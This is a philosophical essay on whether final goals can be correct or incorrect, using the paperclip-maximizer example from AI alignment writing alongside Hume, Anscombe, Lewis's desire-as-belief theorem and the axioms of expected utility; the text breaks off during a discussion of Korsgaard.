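# Whether terminal values can be correct or incorrect, and what follows when agents have different final goals

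## Terminal values and the two claims about them

A terminal value, or final goal, is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it values as a means to its terminal values. Philosophers have long disputed whether we can use reason to judge people's ends or only the means they choose, and most discussions still start with David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that we can judge only the means. The dispute continues in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose goals fit with human ones. Many writers in that literature hold that terminal values are neither correct nor incorrect, and that one agent's terminal values imply nothing for another's. Both claims are ambiguous, because "correct" has at least four meanings when people apply it to a goal, and "imply nothing" could mean denying any of three connections between agents.

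### Means and ends

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), an essay by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduces the distinction with a trip to buy chocolate. A shopper wants chocolate, and a supermarket a mile away has some. She can drive there if she gets into her car, and she can open the car if she has her keys, so she puts them in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. Driving there is now pointless, so she no longer has a reason to get into the car or carry the keys. She takes them out of her pocket and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

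After hearing the news she still wants chocolate, but she immediately stops wanting the things that depended on the supermarket. Chocolate may still not be her terminal value, since she may want it only for the pleasure of eating it. People often use "terminal" loosely, for the highest goal in the plan under discussion. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on a site for alignment research, gives the example of a student who studies only to gain a professional qualification, and whose terminal value is therefore getting a job. He presumably wants the job for the sake of something else. For AI systems, the entry reserves the term for goals at the very top of the hierarchy, which is the usage that matters here.

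Ordinary English uses "want" for both terminal and instrumental values. Someone might say "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin", though he wants the penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. Yudkowsky first tries defining a terminal value as one that is desirable whatever its consequences, but then finds a counterexample. He would not save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet it seems wrong to conclude that he valued her life only as a means. So he replaces the English definition with a small decision model.

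The model has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome for each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0, and the agent believes she will survive with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving the penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the agent gives it. An agent with the same utilities who believed that penicillin causes pneumonia might reverse the two probabilities. Withholding would then have an expected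 utility of 0.9, and the agent would withhold the penicillin because of its different beliefs.

Terminal values, in this model, are the utility function. The black hole is not a problem for the model because an outcome includes everything that follows an action, so "the sister recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is a single outcome with its own utility. The model has no instrumental values because actions lead directly to outcomes, but they return once it includes chains of causes. If being in the car reliably leads to being at the supermarket, a planner saves effort by aiming first at being in the car. Yudkowsky regards this as a shortcut in calculation, which a planner should drop wherever the regularity fails, as it might if getting into the car meant tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

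The model allows for mistakes about penicillin, because its probabilities can fit the medical facts well or badly. It doesn't allow for a mistake about the value of the sister's life, because it contains nothing for the numbers 1 and 0 to fit. This follows from how Yudkowsky set the model up, so it doesn't show that ends can't be mistaken. Someone who thinks they can be will reply that the model leaves something out.

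The model fits humans only roughly. The Alignment Forum entry lists survival, health, friendship, social status, love and curiosity among the terminal values people would have if the theory applied to them, but it says nobody knows whether people have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. Human values also conflict with one another and change over a lifetime.

### A paperclip maximizer, a pencil maximizer and an ordinary person

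The stock example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer, or Clippy, an imagined agent that is highly capable at planning and whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips exist as possible. Writers who use the example usually assume the orthogonality thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* states it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. A pencil maximizer is the same kind of agent, but with pencils as its goal. The third example is an ordinary person who cares about her family, her health, her work, fairness, music and many other things. She has never ranked these, and would probably rank them differently on different days.

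Clippy values paperclips, not its own belief that there are paperclips, so it would turn down a device that merely convinced it that the world was full of them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. Her utility function ranges over what happens to her son. If she had only wanted the pleasant belief that he was doing well, as a philosopher might insist, her sacrifice would make no sense, since she would not be alive to hold that belief.

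Clippy's goal is also distinct from its makers' goal. If a stationery firm built Clippy to earn money, earning money is still not Clippy's goal, and the Alignment Forum entry accordingly excludes the designers' purpose from a system's terminal values. The firm can fairly complain that it built the wrong thing, but that complaint judges Clippy by the firm's intentions. A person who asks whether a final goal is correct usually has some other standard in mind.

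### Four senses of "correct"

Winston, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the first of the two claims: "There are no fundamentally incorrect values", only some that people dislike or find lacking in nuance. Winston adds that even under moral realism (roughly, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks) an AI could work out the moral truth and not care about it. These two remarks are in some tension. If there is a moral truth that Clippy knows and disregards, its beliefs are not mistaken but its goal still fails to meet a standard, so whether the goal is "incorrect" depends on what the word means.

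Calling a terminal value incorrect might mean that it is false, in the way that a belief that a box holds ten paperclips is false if the box holds nine. Philosophers call a state or statement truth-apt if it can be true or false. Terminal values can be correct or incorrect in this sense only if valuing something is, at least in part, a truth-apt state.

The standard might instead be coherence with the agent's other preferences. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to bread and bread to soup has incoherent preferences, and a critic can fault them without judging how good soup is. Instrumental rationality consists of this kind of coherence and skill at choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. Clippy's preferences are coherent because it ranks every outcome by the number of paperclips.

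A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on alignment appeared, uses a standard close to coherence. In the thread *References that treat human values as units of selection*, the commenter agrees that it makes no sense to ask which terminal values are right, in the usual sense of the word, but then imagines a pill that would make you want to kill your family. You should presumably refuse it, the commenter argues, because the new desire would be wrong by the values you hold now, even though you would no longer share that outlook after taking the pill. Coherence alone is not enough to show that the new desire is wrong, since a pill that replaced all your preferences at once might leave you perfectly coherent.

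A more ambitious sense of "correct" appeals to reasons that do not depend on the agent's aims. Suppose Clippy can make one more paperclip by a process that puts a stranger in agony. If agony gives every agent a reason to prevent it, Clippy has that reason even if preventing it produces no paperclips. A terminal value is correct in this sense when such reasons support it, and incorrect when they count decisively against it. Substantive rationality is a standard that judges the content of ends as well as how they fit together and how well an agent pursues them.

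People also say that they were wrong to want something when they mean that they would not have wanted it had they known more. An actor who craves fame for its own sake may become famous, learn what fame involves, and find that he does not care for it. In this sense, a goal is correct if it matches the agent's idealized values, which are what the agent would value if it were fully informed and had reflected well. Because this reflection starts from the agent's own outlook, the result can differ between agents. The ordinary person's goals might change a good deal. Clippy's might not change at all, in which case making paperclips is the correct goal for Clippy in this sense, even if there are strong aim-independent reasons against it.

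Someone who says that values cannot be incorrect may therefore be denying any of four things, and it is possible to deny one without denying all of them. For example, a philosopher can hold that desires are never true or false and still hold that everyone has reason not to want other people to suffer.

### Valuing a thing and judging it valuable

The word "values" is also ambiguous. To value something is to have an attitude toward it, such as wanting it, pursuing it or minding its loss. To judge that something is valuable is to hold a view that can be stated and disputed. A comment on *Alienation and meta-ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with two sentences about Clippy. Agreeing that "Clippy wants to clip" feels very different from agreeing that "Clippy was right when it said it should clip". Anyone who has observed Clippy's behavior will accept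 the first sentence, but accepting the second means agreeing with Clippy about what it should do.

People can have a goal without judging it valuable, or the reverse. A man may collect beer mats devotedly while thinking they have no importance. A woman in a deep depression may judge that her friendships are worth having but feel no motivation to maintain them. Some philosophers would dispute the second description, at least where the judgment is a moral one, because they accept motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging something right necessarily brings some motivation to act on that judgment.

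The claim that terminal values are neither correct nor incorrect is much easier to accept about wanting than about judging. Clippy, as writers on alignment usually describe it, may produce paperclips without making any value judgments, even that paperclips are good.

Philosophers disagree about what a value judgment is, and the main positions have standard names. An example of such a judgment is "It is wrong to turn people into paperclips."

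- Moral realism is the view that some claims about what is right or valuable, perhaps including this one, are true independently of anyone's attitudes.
- Error theory is the view that moral claims try to state such truths and are all false, because there are none.
- Expressivism is the view that moral claims primarily express attitudes or plans, such as opposition to turning people into paperclips, and do not describe facts.
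- Relativism is the view that moral claims can be true or false, but only relative to the standards of some person or group.
- Constructivism is the view that what an agent has reason to value is whatever follows from its own evaluative standpoint.

The commenter who contrasts the two sentences about Clippy takes a mixed position. They think one part of a moral statement describes what the speaker's moral theory endorses and can be true or false, while another part is more like a cheer for the theory.

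### Three questions about agents who differ

The claim that one agent's values imply nothing for another agent's values is about pairs of agents. Suppose Clippy and the pencil maximizer both know every relevant fact about metal, wood and factories, but still want different things. Do they contradict each other?

Many apparent clashes of values are disputes about facts. In Yudkowsky's example, one person says that banning guns will reduce crime and another says that it will increase crime. Both want less crime, and at most one of them is right about how to get it. He doubts that an argument over female circumcision is likewise about how best to serve a shared value. The two maximizers are the extreme case, because they have no factual dispute left. Yudkowsky holds that they don't disagree about anything and are just different optimization processes, each steering the world toward some result.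 A reader in the LessWrong thread *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* objects that they surely disagree about what to optimize. Who is right depends partly on whether the two agents only want different things or also judge that different things are valuable.

A separate question is whether one agent's valuing something is evidence for the other. When a friend with similar tastes loves a film, the ordinary person has some reason to expect to love it too. Perhaps she can learn what is worth wanting for its own sake in a similar way. It is less clear how far this extends beyond humans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Free agents* points out that any two humans have a lot in common that aliens or AIs need not share. The friend's enthusiasm can be informative even if "I love it" and "I don't" are both true, so this sort of evidence does not require the agents to contradict each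 other.

Clippy and the pencil maximizer may each have reason to act differently because of the other, even if they have nothing to teach each other about what to want. If both need electricity from the same power station, each has to consider what the other will do, and a bargain could leave Clippy with more paperclips than a fight would. The ordinary person may also have another kind of reason, if the fact that another agent cares about something is itself a reason for her to accommodate it.

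## Whether a desire can be true or false

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that desires cannot be false. A belief about how many paperclips a box holds can be false, but on his view wanting the box to hold ten cannot.

### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, attacks the idea that reason and passion compete to govern a person, and that a virtuous person lets reason win. "Passion" is his word for desires and emotions of every kind. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, repeats the argument and adds a definition of reason. The two passages together give the following steps:

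1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood, so only something that can be true or false can be contrary to reason.
2. Only something that represents can be true or false. It is true if it matches what it represents and false if it doesn't.
3. A passion does not represent anything.
4. So a passion cannot be true or false, and it cannot be contrary to reason.

Hume admits that people call desires unreasonable, but he thinks they do so only when a false belief is involved, either about the object of the desire or about the means to it. He imagines wanting a fruit he sees at a distance because he wrongly thinks it is delicious, and choosing a way of reaching it that won't work. When someone corrects the first mistake, his longing stops. Clippy could likewise be wrong about whether a warehouse contains wire, or about whether a certain machine can bend it. Once Clippy has the right beliefs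 about wire and machines, Hume would find nothing left to correct.

Hume holds that passions can neither conform to reason nor conflict with it, and he accepts the extreme consequences. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good. But reason doesn't support these preferences either. He also thinks that we can praise and blame actions, although we can't properly call them reasonable or unreasonable. So he could consistently be appalled by someone who would let the world end to avoid a scratched finger.

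The first step of Hume's argument is open to doubt because it defines reason so narrowly. Suppose a passenger tells a driver to turn left when turning left would put the car in a river. There is a very good reason not to give that instruction, even though instructions are never true or false. If using reason includes working out what there is reason to do, a desire could be contrary to reason in the same way. The argument therefore supports the claim that desires can't be false much better than the claim that they can't be wrong in any way.

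### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The same part of the *Treatise* contains Hume's most famous remark about ethics, which people often confuse with the argument about passions. Hume complains that writers on morality begin with statements about what is, such as observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be. He asks them to explain how they deduced the second kind from the first. For example, "this process causes agony" does not entail "we ought not to use this process" without another premise, such as "we ought not to cause agony".

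This is a point about which statements follow from which. It doesn't show that the extra premise can't be true. No set of statements about Monday's weather logically entails that it will rain on Tuesday, but that may still be true. The remark also isn't about desires. Someone could accept that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still think that to desire something is to believe, truly or falsely, that it ought to happen.

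### Direction of fit

Hume's third step looks too strong as he states it. He claims that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than his being over five feet tall does. But unlike a person's height, a desire is about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. His own example of the fruit depends on his wanting one thing and not another.

Later philosophers have used an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) to repair this step. A man goes around town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it but he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective wrote down "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word to "margarine".

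Beliefs are like the detective's record, because a belief that doesn't match the world needs to change. Desires are like the shopping list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), explains the difference by what the two states tend to do. If Clippy believes that a box is full of paperclips and then sees that it is empty, the belief tends to go away, whereas a desire for the box to be full tends to remain and lead Clippy to look for wire to make paperclips.

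Desires have content but don't aim to match the facts, so the desire for a full box isn't false when the box is empty. But there may be another way for a desire to be inaccurate. A man who is afraid of a spider seems to represent it as dangerous, so his fear is misplaced if the spider is harmless. Perhaps a woman who wants chocolate similarly represents chocolate as good. Her desire could then be inaccurate if chocolate isn't good, even though wanting chocolate isn't believing that she has some.

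### Wanting something and taking it to be good

Many philosophers since antiquity have held that we want things only because they seem good to us in some way. If they mean that we always believe what we want is good, there are obvious counterexamples. A smoker trying to quit may badly want a cigarette while believing nothing about smoking it would be good. The collector of beer mats in the previous section thinks his collection has no importance.

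Defenders of the view can reply that seeming is different from believing. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. The cigarette might likewise seem good to the smoker even though he knows it is not, and his desire would then contain a false appearance.

If an impression that something is good merely accompanies a desire, Hume can say that any falsehood is in the impression, as he does with the belief that the fruit is delicious. His third step is threatened only if the impression is part of the desire itself, and it is hard to believe that this is true of every desire. A newborn wants milk, but it seems implausible that milk strikes the baby as good, unless this only means that the baby wants it. Clippy is a clearer case, since it can pursue paperclips without their seeming good to it. Even if this means that Clippy has no real desires,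 its goal isn't a false appearance of goodness, because it isn't an appearance at all.

Even for humans, an appearance of goodness can be false only if there is some fact about what is good. Hume considers the related idea that immorality might come from mistakes about what is right, rather than mistakes of fact. He answers that such a mistake "supposes a real right and wrong" that doesn't depend on our judgments. This is a good objection to explaining wrongness as the making of mistakes, but a moral realist can agree with it, because the realist already thinks there is a real right and wrong.

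### States that are both belief and desire

Another challenge to Hume appeals to mental states with both directions of fit, which some philosophers call "besires". According to the PhilPapers overview *Desire and Motivation*, defenders of besires think that some beliefs, especially moral ones, are themselves motivating states. Suppose a woman judges that she is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam. She would drop this judgment, like any other belief, if she found a flaw in her reasons for it, but it also moves her to give the money.

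The idea of a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, is not contradictory. A belief goes away when the world doesn't match it and a desire persists, but one state can do both if it has to match one thing and bring about another. Her judgment that she is obliged to give should go away if she isn't obliged, and it should persist if she is obliged and hasn't yet given.

The better objection is that the woman might become depressed and keep the judgment but lose the motivation. This would suggest that she had a belief and a desire all along and lost only the desire. A defender can reply that her judgment while depressed isn't quite the one she made before. That is possible, but the reply would be more convincing if there were some sign of the change other than the missing motivation.

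On a weaker view, the belief and the desire are separate states, but the belief can produce the desire without any other desire. Sinhababu, a present-day defender of Hume, rejects this too. He holds that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that reasoning can give people a new desire only if they start from one they already have. On his theory, the woman's reasoning could lead her to want to give to Oxfam only if she already wanted something else, such as to do what morality requires. Bostrom appeals to a Humean theory of motivation in discussing the orthogonality thesis, though he may not need it.

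### Lewis's theorem

The philosopher David Lewis tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) starts with a case that seems to count against Hume. Your department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend and is sensible, fair-minded and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. This belief seems to have moved you to act against your desires.

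Lewis replies that you have more than one kind of desire. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, meaning you feel enthusiastic about it. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it is still a desire and can move you to act. An opponent might say that this cold desire is just your belief about what would be good. Lewis calls this view "desire as belief", and his theorem is meant to refute it.

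The theorem uses two functions. C(A) is your credence in A, which means how confident you are that A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. V(A) is how desirable you find A, on the same scale. Lewis ignores degrees of goodness, so A is either good or not. The thesis is that for every A, if you are rational,

V(A) = C(A is good)

If you are 70 percent confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you desire to degree 0.7 that Meane get it. The equation must still hold as you learn more. Lewis assumes that you learn in the standard Bayesian way, by ruling out the possibilities that conflict with your evidence and scaling up your credences in the rest proportionally.

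He also assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable you find A. Philosophers call this assumption invariance. Suppose a trip to Rome would have a value of 0.9 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and you think the chance of sunshine if you go is 2/3. The trip's desirability is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7. You calculated this by supposing that you go, so learning that you are going gives you no reason to change it.

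These assumptions cause a problem for desire as belief. After you learn A, your credence that A is good is C(A is good | A), your earlier credence that A is good given A. By the thesis, this must now be how desirable you find A. By invariance, you must find A exactly as desirable as you did before, and by the thesis again, that was C(A is good). Therefore

C(A is good | A) = C(A is good)

For the thesis to hold at all times, "A" and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent and remain so whatever you might learn. But ordinary learning can easily make them dependent.

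Let A be "Meane gets the job". Suppose that A and "A is good" are independent and that your credence in each is 0.5. A colleague who knows whether each is true then tells you that at least one of them is.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
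| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that it would be good if Meane got the job has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, since it would be good in two of the three remaining possibilities. According to the thesis, you therefore want Meane to get the job to degree 2/3. But Meane gets the job in only two of the three possibilities, and this is good in one of those two, so your credence that it is good given that it happens is still 1/2. If you then learn that Meane got the job, your desire must fall to 1/2 according to the thesis, but stay at 2/3 according to invariance.

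The update in this example comes from *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017). *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that Lewis's 1988 proof was more complicated, and that the simpler proof about independence comes from his 1996 sequel. It also points out that it doesn't help to say that desires match beliefs about goodness only approximately. If your initial credence that Meane will get the job is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same news raises your credence that it would be good to about 0.99, while your credence that it is good given that it happens remains 0.5.

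The theorem is about people who are unsure what is good, and it has trivial exceptions. Someone who is already certain whether A is good will stay certain whatever she learns about A, so her credences never violate independence.

### Replies to the theorem

The simplest reply changes the equation. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposes that how much you desire A should match your credence that A is good given that A happens:

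V(A) = C(A is good | A)

In the example, this is 1/2 at the start, after your colleague's hint, and after you hear that Meane has got the job. The conflict with invariance disappears, because once you have supposed that A is true, learning A adds nothing. The change also seems sensible, because when you decide how much to want Meane to be hired, you should care about whether it would be good in the cases where it happens.

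In Campbell's reconstruction of Lewis's 1996 reply to Price, Price's equation means that you desire A to the degree that you expect something objectively good to happen if A does. All rational people would then aim at the same ultimate good. Lewis agreed that this view is anti-Humean but said it was not the right kind, because he was looking for one that lets rational people with the same evidence want different things. He set it aside without trying to refute it. Clippy and the pencil maximizer agree about all the facts but want different things. If the view Lewis set aside is true, they can't both be fully rational, and his theorem gives no reason to think it is false.

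Campbell argues that Price's equation need not have this consequence, because different agents could measure desirability against different standards of goodness. Clippy's desires would match its credence that things go well by Clippy's standard, and the pencil maximizer's desires would match its credence that things go well by a different standard. Both would be rational, but it would be odd to say that either had discovered what is objectively good.

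Campbell also thinks that Lewis's proof begs the question. He argues that a believer in desire as belief must hold that your credence in "A is good" always equals your credence that a good state of affairs obtains given A. If so, "A is good" can't be independent of A in the way the table assumes, and no update could cause trouble for the view. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition could have a probability that always matches a conditional probability like this. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument against desire as belief and that the 1976 result is controversial. That is fair, but his defense offers little to anyone who accepts the 1976 result.

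Hájek and Pettit reply that "A is good" may mean different things as your attitudes change. On a simple subjectivist view, saying that hiring Meane is good means saying that you approve of it. The proof assumes that "A is good" expresses one fixed proposition, so a view on which the proposition shifts with your attitudes can avoid the proof's conclusion. Lewis thought this reply was too easy. He saw no reason to call a proposition the proposition that A is objectively good if we can pick a new one each time just to make the numbers match.

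Hájek and Pettit give a more interesting version of this reply that uses "right" instead of "good". Suppose two hikers agree on how much getting home and staying alive matter, but one thinks a bridge is safe and the other thinks it will collapse. If the right action is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences, crossing is right for the first hiker and wrong for the second, though they agree completely about what is good. Since what is right can change with an agent's credences without any change in what is good, even someone who believes in objective goodness can use this reply.

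Bradley and List (2009) reply differently in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, questioning whether the news in the example is a fair test. They separate ordinary facts, such as who gets the job, from evaluative facts, such as whether that outcome is good. They show that agents whose credences about the two are wholly independent can satisfy both desire as belief and invariance, at least for desires about ordinary facts, however many ordinary facts they learn. The colleague's hint mixes the two kinds of fact, so it isn't the sort of evidence Bradley and List allow.

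This shows that the thesis is consistent in some interesting cases, but the requirement is strong. These agents could never learn about value from an ordinary fact. If a wise friend told one of them that a job was worth having, hearing this could not change her opinion of the job. Bradley and List don't claim that the separation is always possible. Where it isn't, they would give up invariance, since if A is evidence about whether A is good, it is no surprise that learning A changes how much you want it. Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson also reject invariance in *Desire Expectation Invariance*. The example of the trip to Rome makes invariance seem hard to give up, but the values of 0.9 and 0.3 stayed fixed in that example, and Bradley and List are thinking of cases where the evaluations themselves are in doubt.

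In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek prove a stronger result than Lewis's and then suggest ways to avoid it. One is to use a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause rather than what they are evidence for. Another is to say that the result applies only to perfectly idealized agents, whose credences are far tidier than any real person's.

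In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be. If you think that hiring Meane has a 50 percent chance of a result with goodness 0.8 and a 50 percent chance of one with 0.2, you should want it to degree 0.5. This version of the thesis seems the easiest to accept. It is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. For that reason, it doesn't settle their dispute. It requires desires to match expectations about goodness, but they could match because the expectations produce the desires, because the desires determine what counts as good for that person, or because the two are the same state.

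### Judgments about value

Lewis's theorem therefore shows only that if rational agents update in the Bayesian way, invariance holds, and "A is good" has a fixed meaning, then how much they want A can't always equal how confident they are that A is good. Some philosophers have drawn much larger conclusions. Graham Oddie, whom Hájek and Pettit quote, argued that Lewis's argument wasn't sound, but thought that if it were, it would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity.

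The proof seems to give realists little reason to worry. It assigns a probability to "A is good", which makes sense only if "A is good" can be true or false. It is an argument against the link between believing this proposition and wanting A. It therefore doesn't affect a realist who never thought the two had to match, and who expects some people to know what is good and not care. An expressivist would deny that judging something good means believing a proposition, but would need some other argument to show it.

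Hume also has an argument about moral judgments. Moral judgments move people to act, he says, and reason alone never moves anyone, so moral judgments can't be conclusions of reason. He supports the second premise by arguing that reasoning about causes affects us only when we already care about the effects. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debts, and the arithmetic wouldn't move him without that desire.

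The merchant example illustrates arithmetic well, but Hume's opponents dispute that judgments about right and wrong work the same way. The first premise is also open to doubt. If the depressed woman still judges that she is obliged to give to Oxfam, then moral judgments don't always move people, and when they do, a separate desire to do what is right may be contributing. Lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a man who is standing on someone's foot because he wants to hurt them. His desire explains why he stays there, but there is still a reason for him to move. The Humean theory of motivation is about reasons that explain what someone does, and it would take a further argument to show that reasons for what he should do also depend on what he wants.

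Hume's account of moral judgment, at least in one passage, implies that moral judgments can be true or false. He asks you to look for the fact that makes a deliberate murder vicious, and says you will find it only in yourself, as a feeling of disapproval. On this account, when you call the murder vicious, you mean that, given your nature, you have this feeling when you think about it. The feeling is a passion, so on his view it can't be false, but the statement that you have it is false if you don't. A realist would say that the judgment is about the murder, not the person judging it, but could agree with Hume that the desire to prevent murders is neither true nor false.

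## What instrumental rationality says about final goals

Even if no desire is ever false, an agent can be instrumentally irrational by choosing bad means to what it wants or by having inconsistent preferences. Writers on alignment usually treat instrumental rationality as neutral about final goals, so on their view Clippy could be perfectly rational. John Broome and Christine Korsgaard have each argued that a purely instrumental standard can't stand on its own.

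### The means-end principle

Way writes in *Instrumental Rationality* that someone who decides to give up smoking and then takes no steps toward it is irrational. But having an end does not always mean that one ought to take the means to it. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2009) imagines planning to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and then finding that he could only get one by stealing it. The reasonable thing to do is to give up the plan.

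A better version of the principle lets you give up the end. If you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you now intend a certain means, you are incoherent unless you either intend the means or give up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the case of a dentist to explain why the belief has to be that you must intend the means. To pull a tooth, she must intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain she knows she will cause.

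This principle applies whatever the end is. If Clippy intends to fill a warehouse with paperclips and believes that it must buy wire to do so, it can comply by buying the wire or by giving up the plan. The same entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. He is coherent if he intends to press the button, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to press it. If reasons come from what is valuable, he presumably ought not to, but if they come only from an agent's strongest desires, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that he should.

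### The four axioms

The decision model in the first section took the agent's utilities as given. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences can be described by such a model. They considered preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each outcome some probability. A modern version of their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
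- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.

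If an agent satisfies all four axioms, it acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Conversely, any agent that ranks gambles by the expected value of some number satisfies the axioms, whatever that number measures.

Suppose Clippy must choose between a machine that would make 100 paperclips for certain and one that has a 0.6 chance of making 250 and would otherwise make none. The second has an expected output of 150, so Clippy chooses it. An agent that counts happy lives would choose the riskier of two policies with the same numbers, by the same calculation. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. Clippy satisfies the axioms better than an ordinary person, who violates completeness because she has never ranked her family, her work and her music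 against one another.

The axioms do exclude some preferences. The diner in the first section prefers soup to salad, salad to bread and bread to soup, which violates transitivity. Suppose she has bread and will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers. She pays a dollar to swap the bread for salad, another to swap the salad for soup, and a third to swap the soup for bread. She now has what she started with and is three dollars poorer, and the waiter can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

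The diner could protect herself by noticing what the waiter is doing and refusing the first swap. By a similar argument, people whose probabilities are incoherent will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose them money. Bostrom (2012) replies in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent who doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or who never bets, has little to lose and may save itself some effort by staying incoherent. So the money pump shows that something is wrong with the diner's preferences more clearly than it explains why she must fix them. It also doesn't show which preference she should drop, since each of the three is fine without the other two.

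### Explaining cycles away

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Both think that no single preference is irrational. A moderate Humean also thinks that some sets of preferences, such as the diner's, are irrational together, but an extreme Humean does not. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

His example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. He would choose Rome over mountaineering, but he would choose mountaineering over staying home. This looks like a cycle. Maurice explains that he would feel like a coward if he stayed home after turning down a mountain, but not if he had only turned down Rome. He therefore sees four outcomes, which he ranks from best to worst:

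1. Staying home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying home after turning down mountaineering

There is no cycle in this list, and Maurice seems reasonable. But the diner can similarly claim that eating bread when she could have had soup is a different outcome from eating bread when she could have had salad. If any difference counts, then nobody's preferences are ever cyclic and transitivity rules nothing out.

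To prevent this, Broome thinks we need a rule about which differences can justify a preference. When it wouldn't be rational to prefer one outcome to another, we could either treat them as the same outcome or treat them as different but require people to be indifferent between them. Either rule makes some preferences irrational because of what they are preferences for, and Humeans deny that a preference can be irrational for that reason.

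James Dreier replies on the Humean's behalf that the agent's own concerns should determine which differences matter. Maurice minds being a coward, so the two ways of staying home are different for him. If he had failed to notice the cycle, or didn't care which offer he had refused, his preferences would be irrational. The diner presumably cares about food and money, not about which dish she turned down. If so, she has lost three dollars and gained nothing she wants.

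This reply is awkward for anyone who thinks that preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose. Maurice can never choose between staying home after refusing Rome and staying home after refusing the mountain, because he doesn't control which trip people offer him. His choices therefore can't reveal whether he prefers one to the other. Hume thought that people have passions they can feel, so he could accept that Maurice's dread of cowardice is real even if his choices never reveal it.

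I think the reply is good enough to keep transitivity from being empty.

It certainly works for Clippy, which cares only about the number of paperclips and so counts two outcomes with the same number as equally good, however they came about. Even if Broome is right, his argument shows only that some preferences must be irrational because of their content. It would take a further argument to show that a preference for paperclips is one of them.

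### Korsgaard's argument

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008, first published 1997) asks why anyone should take the means to her ends. In one of her examples, a woman resolves to overcome her fear by riding a roller coaster, but panics at the last moment and walks away. If her end is just whatever she most wants at the time, then her end is now to escape, and walking away is an excellent means to it. Whatever she did, we could describe her end so that she had pursued it. The principle that she should take the means to her ends therefore couldn't guide her, because she couldn't violate it.

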